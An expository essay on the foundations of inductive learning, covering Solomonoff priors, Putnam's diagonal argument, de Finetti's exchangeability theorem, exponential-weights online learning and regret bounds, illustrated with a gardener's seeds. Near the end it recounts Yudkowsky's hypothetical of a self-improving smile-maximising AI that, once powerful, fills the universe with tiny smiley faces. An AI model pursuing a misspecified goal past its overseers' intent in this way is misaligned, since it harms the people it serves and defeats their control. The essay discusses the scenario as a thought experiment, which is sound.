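In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed extending the learner's list to every process that a computer program can describe. There are only countably many programs, so every such process can have a positive weight. In Hutter's version, a process has the weight 2^−K, where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The bound on total expected error is then K × ln 2, or about 69 nats for a process whose shortest program is 100 bits long. The bound assumes only that the data come from some computable process.

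Positive weights also let a learner become confident that every seed sprouts (θ = 1). The gardener's even prior gives that hypothesis probability zero, and it stays at zero however many seeds sprout. If the gardener instead put half the prior on θ = 1 and spread the rest evenly, 20 sprouts in a row would raise its probability from 1/2 to 21/22. Solomonoff's prior gives positive weight to every value of θ that a program can compute.

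The resulting forecasts can be odd. Hutter shows that a Solomonoff learner who has seen the sun rise every day would give a higher probability to the sun not rising on day 2^20 than on most days with numbers of similar size, because a short program can specify that day. The bound on total prediction error limits the sum of such errors, but it allows them on particular days.

Hutter acknowledges more serious problems. Nobody can compute the forecasts exactly. They also depend on which universal computer one uses to measure program length, and for short sequences they can be arbitrary. Switching computers changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be large compared with a record of 20 seeds. Hutter suggests first giving the learner all of our scientific knowledge, so that the sequence is no longer short.

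Sterkenburg doubts that the theory offers much guidance even as an ideal. He questions its supporters' frequent claim that it justifies Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple hypotheses. The forecasts converge because every computable process has positive weight, and they would also converge under a prior that favoured other processes. The derivation of the bound supports Sterkenburg, since simplicity enters it only through the size of w. Hutter replies in effect that no other computable prior improves the bound by more than a constant, but that constant, too, can be large when data are few.

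Sterkenburg also criticises Solomonoff's description of the theory as a "gold standard" for practical methods to approximate. Any computable method counts as an approximation under a suitable choice of universal computer, and every computable approximation loses the universal convergence that made the ideal attractive. Sterkenburg thinks this leaves little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible.

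### Putnam's diagonal argument

No universal learner can be computable. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued this in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal logic of induction, and Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof. For any computable learner that forecasts a sequence of 0s and 1s, we can build a sequence by computing the learner's forecast at each step and adding the symbol with the lower forecast probability, or either symbol if they are tied. This sequence is computable because the learner is, but the learner never gives the correct next symbol a probability above 1/2.

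With the gardener's even prior, this recipe produces a sequence that alternates between sprouting and failing. The first forecast is 1/2, a tie, so we can let the first seed sprout. The probability of another sprout is then 2/3, so the second seed fails. The forecast returns to 1/2, and the third seed sprouts. The alternation continues forever, and the gardener never detects it.

The ln(1/w) bound shows that no prior can avoid the problem. On a sequence built this way, the learner's log loss is at least ln 2, or 0.69, at every step. If the sequence had a prior weight of 1/1000, the total loss could never exceed 6.9, but it would pass that limit by the tenth step. Any positive weight leads to the same contradiction, so the sequence must have zero weight, and a computable Bayesian always leaves out some computable process. The gardener can add alternation to the list, but there is then another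 sequence on which the enlarged learner loses at least ln 2 at every step.

The argument applies to every computable learner, so it gives frequentists no advantage. Legg and colleagues add that a predictor able to learn all sequences up to a given complexity must have about that complexity itself, so no simple predictor can learn all sequences of moderate complexity.

One response is to start with a modest list and add hypotheses as people think of them. De Heide examines a version by the philosophers Wenmackers and Romeijn and finds that it can lose the convergence guarantee, even once the true hypothesis is on the list. This can happen if people endlessly add hypotheses tailored to the data so far, which keep taking probability away from the true one. De Heide proposes limiting the priors of new hypotheses and treating each one as if it had given the old data the same probability as the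 learner did, so that fitting those data doesn't raise its probability. With these constraints, a version of the guarantee holds again.

### Belot's charge of arrogance

In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) objects to how confident Bayesians must be that they will reach the truth. Convergence theorems imply that Bayesians give probability zero to the sequences on which they would fail. Belot argues that they must do so even when failure is the typical outcome.

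Suppose the gardener notes each year whether a certain pest appears and wonders whether there will ever be a last appearance. No finite record can settle the question. Suppose also that the gardener is open-minded, meaning that after any record, some continuation would raise the gardener's probability of a last appearance to at least 1/2 and another would lower it below 1/2. Belot then constructs a sequence that alternates forever between stretches of years that raise the probability to at least 1/2 and stretches that lower it below 1/2, so the gardener never stops changing their mind.

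Such sequences are typical in a topological sense. Suppose two players take turns extending a finite record. A set of sequences is typical if the player who moves second can always force the resulting sequence into it. Here the second player can do this by adding, on each turn, a stretch that raises the gardener's probability and then one that lowers it. Belot accepts that open-minded non-Bayesian methods also fail on typical sequences, but finds the Bayesian's certainty of avoiding them arrogant.

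*Pride and Probability* (Zaffora Blando, 2024) reviews the replies to Belot. Simon Huttegger questions whether topology should constrain probabilities at all. One of Zaffora Blando's examples makes this reply persuasive. When someone tosses a fair coin forever, the share of heads tends to 1/2 with probability one, but the sequences in which this happens are topologically atypical, so it would be arrogant by Belot's standard to trust the law of large numbers.

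Others change the Bayesian theory instead. Brian Weatherson recommends imprecise probabilities, and Adam Elga drops the requirement that the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive events add up in the usual way. In *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, Nielsen and Stewart (2019) argue that some critics have misread Belot and that there is a more compelling version of the argument.

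A learner with a countable list of hypotheses has the certainty that Belot criticises because she is certain that the list contains the truth. Each hypothesis with positive weight assigns probability zero to the failures, so the mixture does too. A gardener who doubts the list has good reason to doubt the conclusion, but a standard prior cannot represent that doubt.

Whether the charge applies also depends on the question the learner is trying to answer. Zaffora Blando proves that a learner whose prior gives positive probability to every finite record reaches the truth on every sequence, provided that finite data can pin down the answer as closely as one likes. Finite data can settle whether the pest will appear in the next ten years, but not whether it will ever appear for the last time.

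## How exchangeable priors bring the i.i.d. assumption back

A Bayesian can consider trends, cycles and long memories, but most Bayesian models leave them out. The gardener's even prior, which treats the seeds as exchangeable, is typical. Around 1930 Bruno de Finetti proved that a learner with an exchangeable prior forecasts exactly as if the data were i.i.d. draws from an unknown distribution.

### De Finetti's theorem

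Imagine a coin that people could go on tossing forever, and someone who gives the same probability to any two records of the same length with the same number of heads. The theorem states that this person's probability for a particular record of h heads and t tails has the form

∫ θ^h × (1 − θ)^t μ(dθ)

where μ is a set of weights on the values of θ from 0 to 1, adding up to one. The expression before μ is the probability of the record if the tosses are independent and each lands heads with probability θ. The integral averages this over θ. An infinite exchangeable sequence is therefore a mixture of i.i.d. sequences, and the mixing weights act as the prior.

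Suppose the weights are 1/2 on θ = 0.8 and 1/2 on θ = 0.2. The probability of two heads in a row is then (0.64 + 0.04)/2 = 0.34. A head followed by a tail has probability 0.16, as does a tail followed by a head. The first toss lands heads with probability 1/2, but after one head the probability of another is 0.68.

Only one set of weights fits a given person's probabilities. Anyone who judges the order of the tosses irrelevant already has a prior over θ, even if they have never heard of θ. As Craiu and colleagues note, θ is also the long-run share of heads, so this prior amounts to an opinion about that share.

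In *De Finetti's Gambit*, Wolfgang Schwarz (2025) sketches a proof that starts from finite urns. It treats the n tosses as the start of a longer series of N. If we knew how many heads the whole series contained, every arrangement would be equally probable, so the first n tosses would behave like balls drawn without replacement from an urn of N balls. In a large urn, taking out a few balls hardly changes the mix. If half the balls are red, the probability of drawing two reds is 0.222 with 10 balls and 0.2497 with 1,000, against 0.25 for independent draws. As N grows without limit, the draws become independent, and our uncertainty about the share of heads in the whole series becomes the prior over θ.

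The proof needs a series that could continue indefinitely, and the theorem can fail without one. Suppose someone draws both balls from an urn holding one red and one black. Red then black and black then red each have probability 1/2, so the draws are exchangeable, but two reds are impossible. In a mixture of i.i.d. sequences, the probability of two reds is the average of θ², which is zero only if all the weight is on θ = 0, and then no red ball would ever appear. In *Separate Exchangeability as Modeling Principle in Bayesian Nonparametrics*, Rebaudo, Lin and Müller (2021) call a finite sequence "extendable" if it could be the start of an infinite exchangeable one. Twenty seeds from a sack of many thousands are close enough to extendable for a gardener's purposes, but twenty from a packet of 25 are not.

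### The rule of succession

With the even prior, every number of heads from 0 to n is equally probable before the tosses begin, so each has probability 1/(n + 1). Exchangeability divides this equally among all the orders in which h heads and t tails can come, which gives each particular record a probability of

h! × t! / (n + 1)!

To find the probability that the next toss lands heads, divide the probability of the record with one more head by the probability of the record itself:

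[(h + 1)! × t! / (n + 2)!] / [h! × t! / (n + 1)!] = (h + 1)/(n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. For 14 sprouts among 20 seeds it gives 15/22, the gardener's forecast.

The same rule describes a process with no unknown θ. An urn starts with one blue ball and one red ball. After each draw, someone puts the ball back and adds another of the same colour. Once h of n draws have been blue, the urn holds h + 1 blue balls out of n + 2, so the next draw is blue with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2). *Polya's Urn*, a web page on this process, concludes that it gives every sequence of colours the same probability as tossing a coin whose bias was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An observer who sees only the colours therefore could never tell which process produced them.

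### Twenty alternating outcomes

Now suppose that 20 outcomes come in strict alternation, 0101 and so on, ending with a 1. There are ten of each, so the rule of succession gives the next outcome a probability of 11/22, or 1/2, of being a 1. Ten ones can fall among 20 places in 184,756 ways, and the even prior gives this particular record a probability of

1/(21 × 184,756) = 1/3,879,876

A first-order Markov model, in which each outcome depends only on the one before, does far better. Let the first outcome be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and put separate even priors on the probability of a 1 after a 0 and the probability of a 0 after a 1. In the record, a 1 followed a 0 on ten occasions out of ten. The rule of succession gives this a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11 = 1/11. A 0 followed a 1 on nine occasions out of nine, which has a probability of 1/10. The whole record therefore has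 a probability of

1/2 × 1/11 × 1/10 = 1/220

That is about 17,600 times the probability under the exchangeable prior. A learner that initially gave 1% probability to the Markov model and 99% to the exchangeable prior now favours the Markov model by about 178 to 1, and expects a 0 next with probability 0.91. If it had given the Markov model zero probability, it could never learn the pattern, like the gardener facing the alternating sequence in Putnam's argument.

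Every exchangeable prior has this problem, not only the even one. The record 01101011000110010110 has ten 0s and ten 1s, as the alternating record does, so an exchangeable prior must give the same forecast after both. Yet most people would expect the alternation to continue and would have no idea how the irregular record goes on. Schwarz uses such a pair in *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?* to argue that rational probabilities should not be exchangeable.

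Allowing for the pattern can raise the learner's log loss only slightly. The Markov model gives the irregular record a probability of 1/3,880,800, almost exactly that given by the exchangeable prior, so the learner's weight on the Markov model stays at about 1%. By the ln(1/w) bound, the learner's total log loss on any sequence exceeds that of the exchangeable prior by at most ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats.

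### Symmetry of belief or independence in the world

De Finetti did not regard θ as a property of the coin. According to Craiu and colleagues, he introduced the term "exchangeable" to replace "independent events of unknown probability", which he considered a misnomer. Such events aren't independent for the observer, as with the gardener's seeds. In a 1974 preface quoted in the blog post *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)*, de Finetti writes that frequentists can hardly explain what it means for single events to be equally probable and independent. He presents exchangeability as a bridge between their approach and his own.

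Donald Gillies's chapter *The subjective theory* (2000) explains the view behind this. For de Finetti, a person's probability for an event is the rate at which they would bet on it. The bets must be coherent, meaning that no opponent can choose stakes that make the person lose whatever happens. Coherence implies the axioms of probability but leaves people free to disagree about almost everything else. This makes it puzzling that some probabilities look like plain facts, such as the 1/6 for each face of a well-balanced die. Frank Ramsey, who developed the subjective theory independently, accepted that some probabilities are objective, but de Finetti explained them all as beliefs. People who judge the rolls exchangeable, and whose priors don't exclude any value of θ, will come to nearly the same forecasts after enough rolls, so they will talk as if they had measured something in the die.

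Schwarz gives an argument for treating θ as only a summary of a symmetry in our beliefs about outcomes. In Schwarz's thought experiment, God sets a coin's chance of heads on a dial and then chooses every outcome separately. Any setting strictly between 0 and 1 is compatible with any outcomes, so it's hard to see why we should learn anything about the dial from them. If θ only summarises a symmetry in our beliefs, this puzzle does not arise, because Bayes' rule for θ follows from de Finetti's theorem. But Schwarz also objects that a strict follower of de Finetti could not say that radium atoms have a half-life.

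Gillies objects that the judgement of exchangeability is safe only for someone who already believes that the outcomes are independent. His example is a game called "red or blue". A score starts at 0 or −1, depending on the toss of a fair coin. On each go, another toss raises or lowers the score by 1, and the result is blue if the score is then 0 or more and red if it is below 0. Both colours are equally probable on every go, but the results depend heavily on one another, because a score far above zero takes a long time to fall below zero. The first 20 results all have the same colour about 26% of the time, compared with once in 524,288 attempts for 20 independent tosses of a fair coin.

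Suppose a Bayesian who knows nothing about the mechanism uses the even prior and sees 20 blues. The forecast probability of blue on the next go is 21/22, about 95%, which is close to the correct 97%. But an exchangeable prior gives the same 95% for the thousandth go, when the correct probability is about 57%. More data would not help, because the share of blues in this game never converges, yet the Bayesian grows increasingly certain of its long-run value.

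A blogger's summary, *Gillies’ Philosophical Theories of Probability, Chapter 4* (2014), reports Gillies's view that there seem to be objective probabilities in the world. The game alone doesn't establish this. Coherence doesn't require anyone to treat the colours as exchangeable, and a Bayesian who suspects long runs can give some weight to hypotheses that produce them, as the learner with 1% on the Markov model did, without believing in objective chances. The objection is still hard to answer as a warning about practice, because someone who adopts an exchangeable prior has to be certain that order is irrelevant, and Bayes' rule can't undo that certainty, whatever the data.

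### Whether exchangeability assumes any less

Vovk argues that for infinite sequences the i.i.d. and exchangeability assumptions are the same. Suppose a statistician chooses in advance a set that has a probability of at most 1% under every i.i.d. distribution, and plans to reject the i.i.d. assumption if the data fall in that set. An exchangeable distribution is an average of i.i.d. ones, and an average can't exceed its largest term, so the set also has a probability of at most 1% under every exchangeable distribution. Any result that counts against one assumption therefore counts equally against the other. Vovk finds this argument compelling but mentions that a friendly reviewer did not.

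The argument compares all i.i.d. distributions with all exchangeable ones. In practice, a Bayesian uses one particular exchangeable distribution and so assumes more than a frequentist who says only that the data are i.i.d. With a uniform prior, for instance, the Bayesian assigns a probability of 2/3 to the first two seeds having the same outcome, while the frequentist makes no such forecast.

A finite sequence can be exchangeable without being close to i.i.d., as with the shuffled numbers from 1 to 20. Conformal prediction requires only exchangeability, so it can be used in such cases. But most Bayesian models set no limit on the number of observations, and the theorem applies to them in full. Rebaudo and colleagues state that infinite exchangeability in Bayesian learning is equivalent to the frequentist i.i.d. assumption.

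Vovk quotes the statistician Philip Dawid as saying that "97% of everything done in statistics and machine learning" still assumes "a bag of exchangeable goodies", which Dawid found limiting and boring. The 97% is not a measured figure, but the complaint has a long history. When Jacob Bernoulli assumed i.i.d. data for his law of large numbers, Leibniz objected in letters that causes do not remain constant. Vovk has shared Dawid's feeling for decades, but he is also impressed by the power of the methods built on these assumptions and remains unsure whether i.i.d. data are a good place to start.

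Schwarz suggests that people keep using exchangeable priors, even though ideal reasoners might not, because these priors are easier to store and update. Fifty tosses of a coin have more than 1.1 quadrillion possible records, and a person whose probabilities had no symmetry would need to store a number for each and update them all after every toss. A prior from the beta family, which includes the even prior, needs only two numbers, and each toss adds 1 to one of them. By contrast, Solomonoff's uncomputable prior almost never gives two records of the same length the same probability.

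### Partial exchangeability and hierarchical models

De Finetti regarded exchangeability as a limiting case, in which the analogy between events is complete. In 1938 he proposed a weaker condition, partial exchangeability, for data that come in groups, such as patients in several hospitals. It requires that reordering the patients within each hospital leave the joint probability unchanged, though moving a patient from one hospital to another may change it.

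A version of the theorem still holds if every group could grow indefinitely. Each hospital then has its own unknown distribution, its patients are i.i.d. draws from that distribution, and the prior covers all the distributions jointly. Rebaudo and colleagues describe two extremes. If the prior makes all the distributions identical, it no longer matters which hospital a patient is in, and the patients are fully exchangeable. If the prior makes the distributions independent, patients in one hospital provide no information about those in another. Most applications fall in between, so each hospital's data inform forecasts for the other hospitals, but less than they inform forecasts for its own patients.

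Hierarchical models are the usual way to build such a prior. Suppose the gardener buys sacks from one supplier, and the share of seeds that sprout varies from sack to sack around an average of 0.7, with a standard deviation of about 0.14. A beta distribution with this average and spread has the same effect as having seen ten seeds from the new sack, seven of which sprouted. If one of the first four seeds from that sack sprouts, the forecast probability that the next one will sprout is (7 + 1)/(10 + 4), or 0.57, which lies between the sack's own rate of 0.25 and the supplier's average of 0.7. After 10 sprouts from 40 seeds, the forecast drops to 17/50, or 0.34, because the 40 seeds from the sack now count for more than the prior's ten. A full hierarchical model would also put priors on the average and the spread and estimate both from the sacks.

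The model still makes the i.i.d. assumption, but one level up, because it treats the sacks' sprouting rates as independent draws from one distribution. If the supplier sells older seed each year, the model will be wrong about the next sack in the same way the simpler model was wrong about the drifting spam filter.

Some data belong to two kinds of group at once. Craiu and colleagues describe a trial in which randomly chosen drivers each test several brands of tyre. They model the wear on a tyre as a common baseline plus a brand effect, a driver effect and a random error. Two readings that share a driver or a brand then tend to be more alike than two that share neither. Grouping the readings by brand alone would ignore that the same drivers appear in every group. Rebaudo and colleagues recommend separate exchangeability for such tables, which allows one to reorder whole rows and whole columns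 but not single entries. The tyre model again assumes that the brand effects, the driver effects and the errors are each i.i.d.

For sequences in time, one can require only that two records have the same probability if they start with the same outcome and contain the same number of each kind of transition, such as from 0 to 1. This condition is called Markov exchangeability, and the model that detected the alternation satisfies it. But that model misses other patterns. If the outcomes run 00110011 and so on for 20 places, each symbol follows itself about as often as it follows the other, so the model gives the correct next outcome, 0, a probability of only 5/11.

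Bissiri and Walker (2025), in *Bayesian analysis with conditionally identically distributed sequences*, weaken exchangeability differently. They require that, whatever has been observed so far, the forecast for the next observation is also the forecast for each later one. The order of past observations can then affect the forecasts. There are still a prior and a posterior, and one can compute the posterior by simulating the observations not yet seen. The condition suits people who would like to assume i.i.d. data but find exact exchangeable updating too laborious. But it excludes forecasts that follow an alternating pattern, such as a 0 next and a 1 after that.

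Schwarz doubts that rational probabilities must have any of these symmetries, and suggests reserving some weight for a finite list of simple patterns while leaving the rest exchangeable. The two parts don't interfere, because an i.i.d. process with θ strictly between 0 and 1 gives any single infinite sequence probability zero. The reserved weight can be tiny. If the hypothesis "0101 forever" starts with a weight of one in a million and the even prior over θ has the rest, the odds after 20 alternating outcomes are about 3.9 to 1 in favour of the pattern, and each further outcome that fits roughly doubles them.

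## Frequentist guarantees that hold for any data sequence

In *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* (2014), Jacob Steinhardt called it a myth that frequentist methods need i.i.d. data and gave online learning as a counterexample. In online learning, observations arrive one at a time and the learner predicts each one before seeing it. Theorists can prove guarantees that hold for every possible sequence of observations, even one that an opponent picks to make the learner fail.

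Steinhardt imagines someone who bets on horse races and knows nothing about horses. Before each race, the bettor sees which horse each of N advisers is backing. No method can guarantee good bets, because all the advisers may be ignorant. But some methods guarantee that, after enough races, the bettor will have done almost as well on average as whichever adviser turns out to be best. This holds even with a billion advisers whose mistakes are correlated in complicated ways.

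The i.i.d. theory bounded the probability of a mistake on a new case. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi point out in *Prediction, Learning, and Games* that defining such a risk requires a probability model, so their basic measure is the learner's total loss over many rounds. Online learning evaluates the learner by its regret, which is this total loss minus that of the best fixed predictor in a given class on the same data.

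### Exponential weights

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) shows that following whichever adviser has the best record so far can fail badly. Suppose one adviser always predicts that a seed will sprout, another always predicts that it will fail, and the gardener follows the second when their records are tied. If 20 seeds alternate between sprouting and failing, starting with a sprout, the gardener is wrong about all 20, while each adviser is wrong about only 10. Every method without randomness has this weakness, because an opponent who knows the method can work out the next prediction and choose the other outcome.

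The exponential-weights algorithm therefore chooses at random:

1. Give each of the N advisers a weight of 1.
2. Pick one adviser by lot, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and follow the advice.
3. Once the outcome is known, multiply each adviser's weight by exp(−η × loss). The loss lies between 0 and 1, and η is a positive number called the learning rate.
4. Go back to step 2 for the next round.

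To bound the regret, follow the total weight W, which starts at N. Each round multiplies W by the average of exp(−η × loss) over the advisers, weighted by their chances of being picked. The proof of Hoeffding's inequality bounds averages of this kind, and the same bound applies here. The average is at most exp(−η × expected loss + η²/8). After T rounds, therefore,

W ≤ N × exp(−ηL + Tη²/8)

where L is the learner's total expected loss. But W is also at least as large as the best adviser's own weight, exp(−ηL\*), where L\* is that adviser's total loss. Putting the two together and taking logarithms gives

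L − L\* ≤ ln N/η + Tη/8

A larger η shrinks the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest at η = √(8 ln N/T), which gives

L − L\* ≤ √(T ln N/2)

With a billion advisers and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.41, so a loss of 1 reduces an adviser's weight by about a third. The total regret is at most 102, or about 0.10 per round. With η set for 10,000 rounds instead, the regret per round is at most about 0.03.

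The i.i.d. theory used Hoeffding's bound to average over the seeds that might have come from the sack. Here the average is over the advisers that the learner might have picked. Because the learner picks an adviser at random, it doesn't have to assume any randomness in the data. The opponent may know the weights but must choose the outcome without knowing which adviser the learner picks. Unlucky draws can also add to the loss, but over 1,000 rounds they add more than 0.04 per round less than 5% of the time.

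In some problems, the learner doesn't need to choose at random. When the advisers give numerical forecasts and the loss is, say, the squared error, the learner can use the weighted average of the forecasts, and the guarantee holds with certainty.

### Bayes' rule as a special case

If the advisers give probabilities and the learner uses log loss, ln(1/p), with η = 1, the factor exp(−loss) is p, the probability that the adviser gave to the outcome. Multiplying each adviser's weight by p is Bayes' rule with equal priors, and the weighted average of the forecasts is the Bayesian mixture.

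Log loss has no upper limit, so the derivation above doesn't apply, but the Bayesian's ln(1/w) bound does. With equal priors on N advisers, w is 1/N, so the regret is at most ln N on any sequence. For a billion advisers, this is 20.7 nats, regardless of the number of rounds.

A Bayesian and a frequentist can thus justify the same procedure differently. The Bayesian can treat the weights as degrees of belief about which adviser describes the process correctly. The frequentist can believe that all the advisers are wrong and still defend the procedure by its performance on the worst possible sequence.

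The starting weights need not be equal. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) calls them a prior and bounds the regret relative to each adviser by ln(1/w)/η, where w is that adviser's starting weight. The bound applies to log loss and to some other losses that reward averaging. Unequal weights allow an infinite list of advisers, and Steinhardt uses a similar idea to build a frequentist counterpart of Solomonoff induction. It competes with every computer program without assuming that the data are i.i.d. or computable. For losses between 0 and 1, a suitable η keeps the average regret relative to a 100-bit program at about 0.06 or less over 10,000 rounds. This version is no more practical than Solomonoff's, because by Putnam's argument no computable learner can compete with all computable predictors.

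When the loss counts mistakes, the match with Bayes is looser. A Bayesian who thought that the right adviser errs 40% of the time, independently in each round, would also cut an adviser's weight by a third after each mistake. But this Bayesian would predict the more probable outcome instead of choosing at random. On the alternating seeds, a Bayesian who listened only to the two constant advisers could be wrong every time.

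The Bayesian link extends to continuous classes. *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids* (2026) restates a 2005 result by Kakade and Ng about logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. With a normal prior on d coefficients, the regret after n observations is of order d ln(Bn), where B limits the size of the best coefficients. The regret grows only logarithmically with n, as in Hutter's bound for continuous parameters.

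Bayesian mixtures can also produce frequentist coverage. In *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing*, Kirschner, Krause and colleagues (2025) build a confidence set from every value of θ whose likelihood is at least δ times the probability the mixture assigns to the data. By Ville's inequality, the true value stays in this set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. For the gardener's 14 sprouts from 20 seeds, the even prior and δ = 0.05, the set runs from 0.37 to 0.92. The ordinary confidence interval was narrower, from 0.46 to 0.88, but its guarantee holds only if the gardener checks once, after 20 seeds. The wider interval remains valid even if the gardener checks after every seed and stops at any point.

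The method does not require i.i.d. data in general, and later experiments may depend on earlier results. But its basic form requires the problem to be realizable. For the gardener, this means each seed must sprout with the same probability θ whatever the earlier seeds did, which is the i.i.d. assumption. So this coverage guarantee, unlike the regret bound, needs a model of the data.

### Threshold rules and the Littlestone dimension

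A method that works on every sequence also works on i.i.d. data. The gardener with 1,000 rules and 530 seeds could run exponential weights on the seeds, average the weights over all the rounds, and pick a rule at random for each new seed, using the averaged weights as probabilities. If the seeds are i.i.d., the expected error on a new seed exceeds the best rule's by at most the average regret, about 0.08.

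The reverse doesn't hold. Rakhlin explains in the lecture notes *Online Methods in Machine Learning* that learning from arbitrary sequences is harder in general, although in many cases it is no harder. Threshold functions are an extreme case in which it is much harder. With i.i.d. data they are among the easiest rules to learn, since their VC dimension is only 1.

Suppose an opponent chooses seeds weighing up to 64 mg, and a coin toss decides whether each one sprouts. The first seed weighs 32 mg. If it sprouts, the next weighs 16 mg, and if it doesn't, the next weighs 48 mg. Each new seed's weight is the midpoint of the range in which the threshold could still lie. Whatever method the gardener uses, about half the predictions will be wrong. Yet after any number of seeds, some threshold fits all the results, so the expected regret grows by half a mistake per seed.

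The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of rounds for which an opponent can do this. The opponent may choose each example in light of the earlier labels, but every possible series of labels must fit some rule in the class. The VC dimension is never larger, because it requires the opponent to fix all the examples in advance. The Littlestone dimension of thresholds is infinite. Dawid and Tewari give the general theorem that, for yes-or-no predictions, a class is learnable online if and only if its Littlestone dimension is finite.

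The opponent needs ever finer differences in weight. If the gardener's scale reads only whole milligrams, seeds under 64 mg allow just 64 distinct thresholds, and after six seeds the opponent has no finer differences left to use. Exponential weights then works again. The infinite dimension is therefore less of a problem for a gardener with a real scale than it sounds, though such fine distinctions may matter in other problems.

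Dawid and Tewari do not assume that the data are i.i.d. but let them come from any stochastic process, with any dependence or drift. They compare a rule's average expected loss with that of the best rule in the class, where each expectation is conditional on the earlier observations. They prove that a class is learnable in this sense exactly when it is learnable online, so assuming only that the data are random does not make more classes learnable. If the Littlestone dimension is infinite, then for every method and every sample size some process makes the expected excess error at least 1/8.

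They get the same answer when the learner must choose a new rule before each observation. This version can't be easier than online learning, because any fixed sequence is a random process in which each observation has probability 1. The two versions differ in which methods work. If the learner chooses one rule after seeing all the data, picking the one with the lowest training error is enough for any learnable class. That method can fail when the learner must predict before each observation, as it did with the alternating seeds. For these guarantees, assuming the data are random doesn't help unless one also restricts the process, for instance by assuming i.i.d. data or dependence that fades.

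### Ryabko's two theorems

A learner can assume that one of a class of processes generates the data, or only try to do as well as the best process in the class. In *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors*, Ryabko (2019) proves a theorem about each approach, using expected log loss.

For any class of processes, however large, and any forecasting method, there is a Bayesian mixture of processes from the class that does almost as well as that method whenever the true process is in the class. After n observations, the mixture's total expected loss is at most 8 log₂ n bits higher, apart from smaller terms. That is about 80 bits for 1,000 observations, or 0.08 bits per observation, and about 160 bits for a million. The theorem doesn't show how to find such a prior, which could be hard.

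If the true process may be outside the class, every Bayesian mixture can fail. Ryabko's example uses a huge set of experts, each tied to a different infinite sequence of 0s and 1s in which, say, 30% of the symbols are 1s. As long as the data match an expert's sequence, that expert predicts a 1 with probability 30%. After the first mismatch, it predicts the symbol 2 forever.

When the data follow one of the sequences, the expert tied to it loses about 0.88 bits per symbol. A Bayesian has to spread the prior over uncountably many experts, and the share of weight on those that still match the data shrinks exponentially. This adds another 0.88 bits per symbol on average, so the Bayesian's regret grows in proportion to n. The Bayesian's total loss is 1.76 bits per symbol, compared with 1 bit for a forecaster who always gives 0 and 1 equal probabilities. A forecaster who always gives a 1 a probability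 of 30% would match the best expert, but none of the experts does this on every sequence.

Ryabko argues that any other way of combining these experts would also fail, including the methods of online learning, so the example does not favor frequentist methods. Ryabko stresses that the conclusions are not about Bayesian versus non-Bayesian inference. The example also needs an uncountable set of experts. With a countable set, a Bayesian's regret relative to each expert never exceeds a constant.

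Ryabko recommends making the model large enough to contain the true process, even if the average error never falls to zero. For example, a model might allow the distribution to change abruptly at unpredictable times. A Bayesian could learn each stretch between changes and accept some loss after every change. This is good advice for someone who can describe what they don't know, but nobody can check that the enlarged model contains the true process.

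### What low regret is worth

Low regret means doing almost as well as the best predictor in the class, but that predictor may be bad. On the alternating seeds, a gardener with the two constant advisers could have almost no regret and still be wrong half the time. Adding advisers helps only up to a point. If the list included every possible series of predictions for T seeds, one of them would be perfect. But N would then be 2^T, and the bound on the average regret would be 0.59, which is higher than the error rate of 0.5 from tossing a coin.

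The assumption is therefore now about the list of models rather than the data. Steinhardt accepts this and says that if at least one model on the list has an error of at most some amount, the method's error will exceed that amount by at most the average regret. Assuming that the list contains a model with low error is weaker than assuming that it contains the true process. Like the i.i.d. assumption, though, it concerns data that have not arrived yet. The owner of the spam filter may have had low regret on 530 emails, but if spammers change their methods tomorrow, every filter on the list may fail.

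A limit on total regret also allows heavy losses in a few rounds. With a billion advisers and 10,000 rounds, the limit is 322, and the learner could incur all of that regret in the last few hundred rounds. The problem is worse when some mistakes cost far more than others. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates the theorem for losses above 1, and the best bound then grows in proportion to the largest possible loss. If most mistakes cost £1 but a rare one can cost £1 million, the limit for these 10,000 rounds becomes £322 million. That limit allows 322 of the £1 million mistakes, so it is worthless to someone who would be ruined by one.

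### Yudkowsky's reply

In a comment on Steinhardt's essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, objected that Bayesianism is a background epistemology and was never meant to be a toolbox of algorithms. On this view, when a frequentist algorithm works, there should be a Bayesian explanation of why. Exponential weights under log loss fits this description. The lottery is harder to explain, because someone who maximises expected payoff under fixed beliefs never needs to choose at random.

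*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* argues that looking for Bayesian explanations has not been very productive, and that people who discover new statistical methods generally start from other principles. That may be true, but Yudkowsky's claim is about what makes methods good, not how people find them.

The other objection concerns a change of context. Yudkowsky describes a self-improving AI system that maximises smiles. At first it does this by making people happy, so its record looks excellent, but once it is powerful enough, it fills the universe with tiny smiley faces. Yudkowsky doubts that Steinhardt's methods could deal with this, and suggests a Bayesian learner that asks its programmers what they want whenever its models leave this unclear.

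Steinhardt answered that an online learner could have a similar action, called "query programmer", with a small fixed loss, and argued that Bayesians have the same underlying problem. For any program that fits the past, another that is not much longer behaves identically until the next decision and then makes that decision disastrous. A Bayesian gives the second program a lower prior, but the past data fit both programs equally well.

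Both proposals were only sketches. Yudkowsky is right that a low-regret record provides no protection when the context changes, but Steinhardt's answer also seems right. The spam filter's owner had the same difficulty with two hypotheses that agreed on all 530 emails but disagreed about the thousandth. A learner of either kind can detect that its predictors disagree about a new case, and asking someone is then sensible because the past data can't show which predictor is right.

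### Infra-Bayesianism

The AI system in Yudkowsky's example also affects what it will observe later. A bettor learns which horse won regardless of the bet they placed, so they can score every adviser. An agent that acts on its environment usually can't see what its other actions would have led to. Theorists therefore often give the agent a list of possible environments and require it to have low regret in each one relative to the best policy for that environment. Meeting this requirement guarantees little about how the agent will perform in environments that are not on the list.

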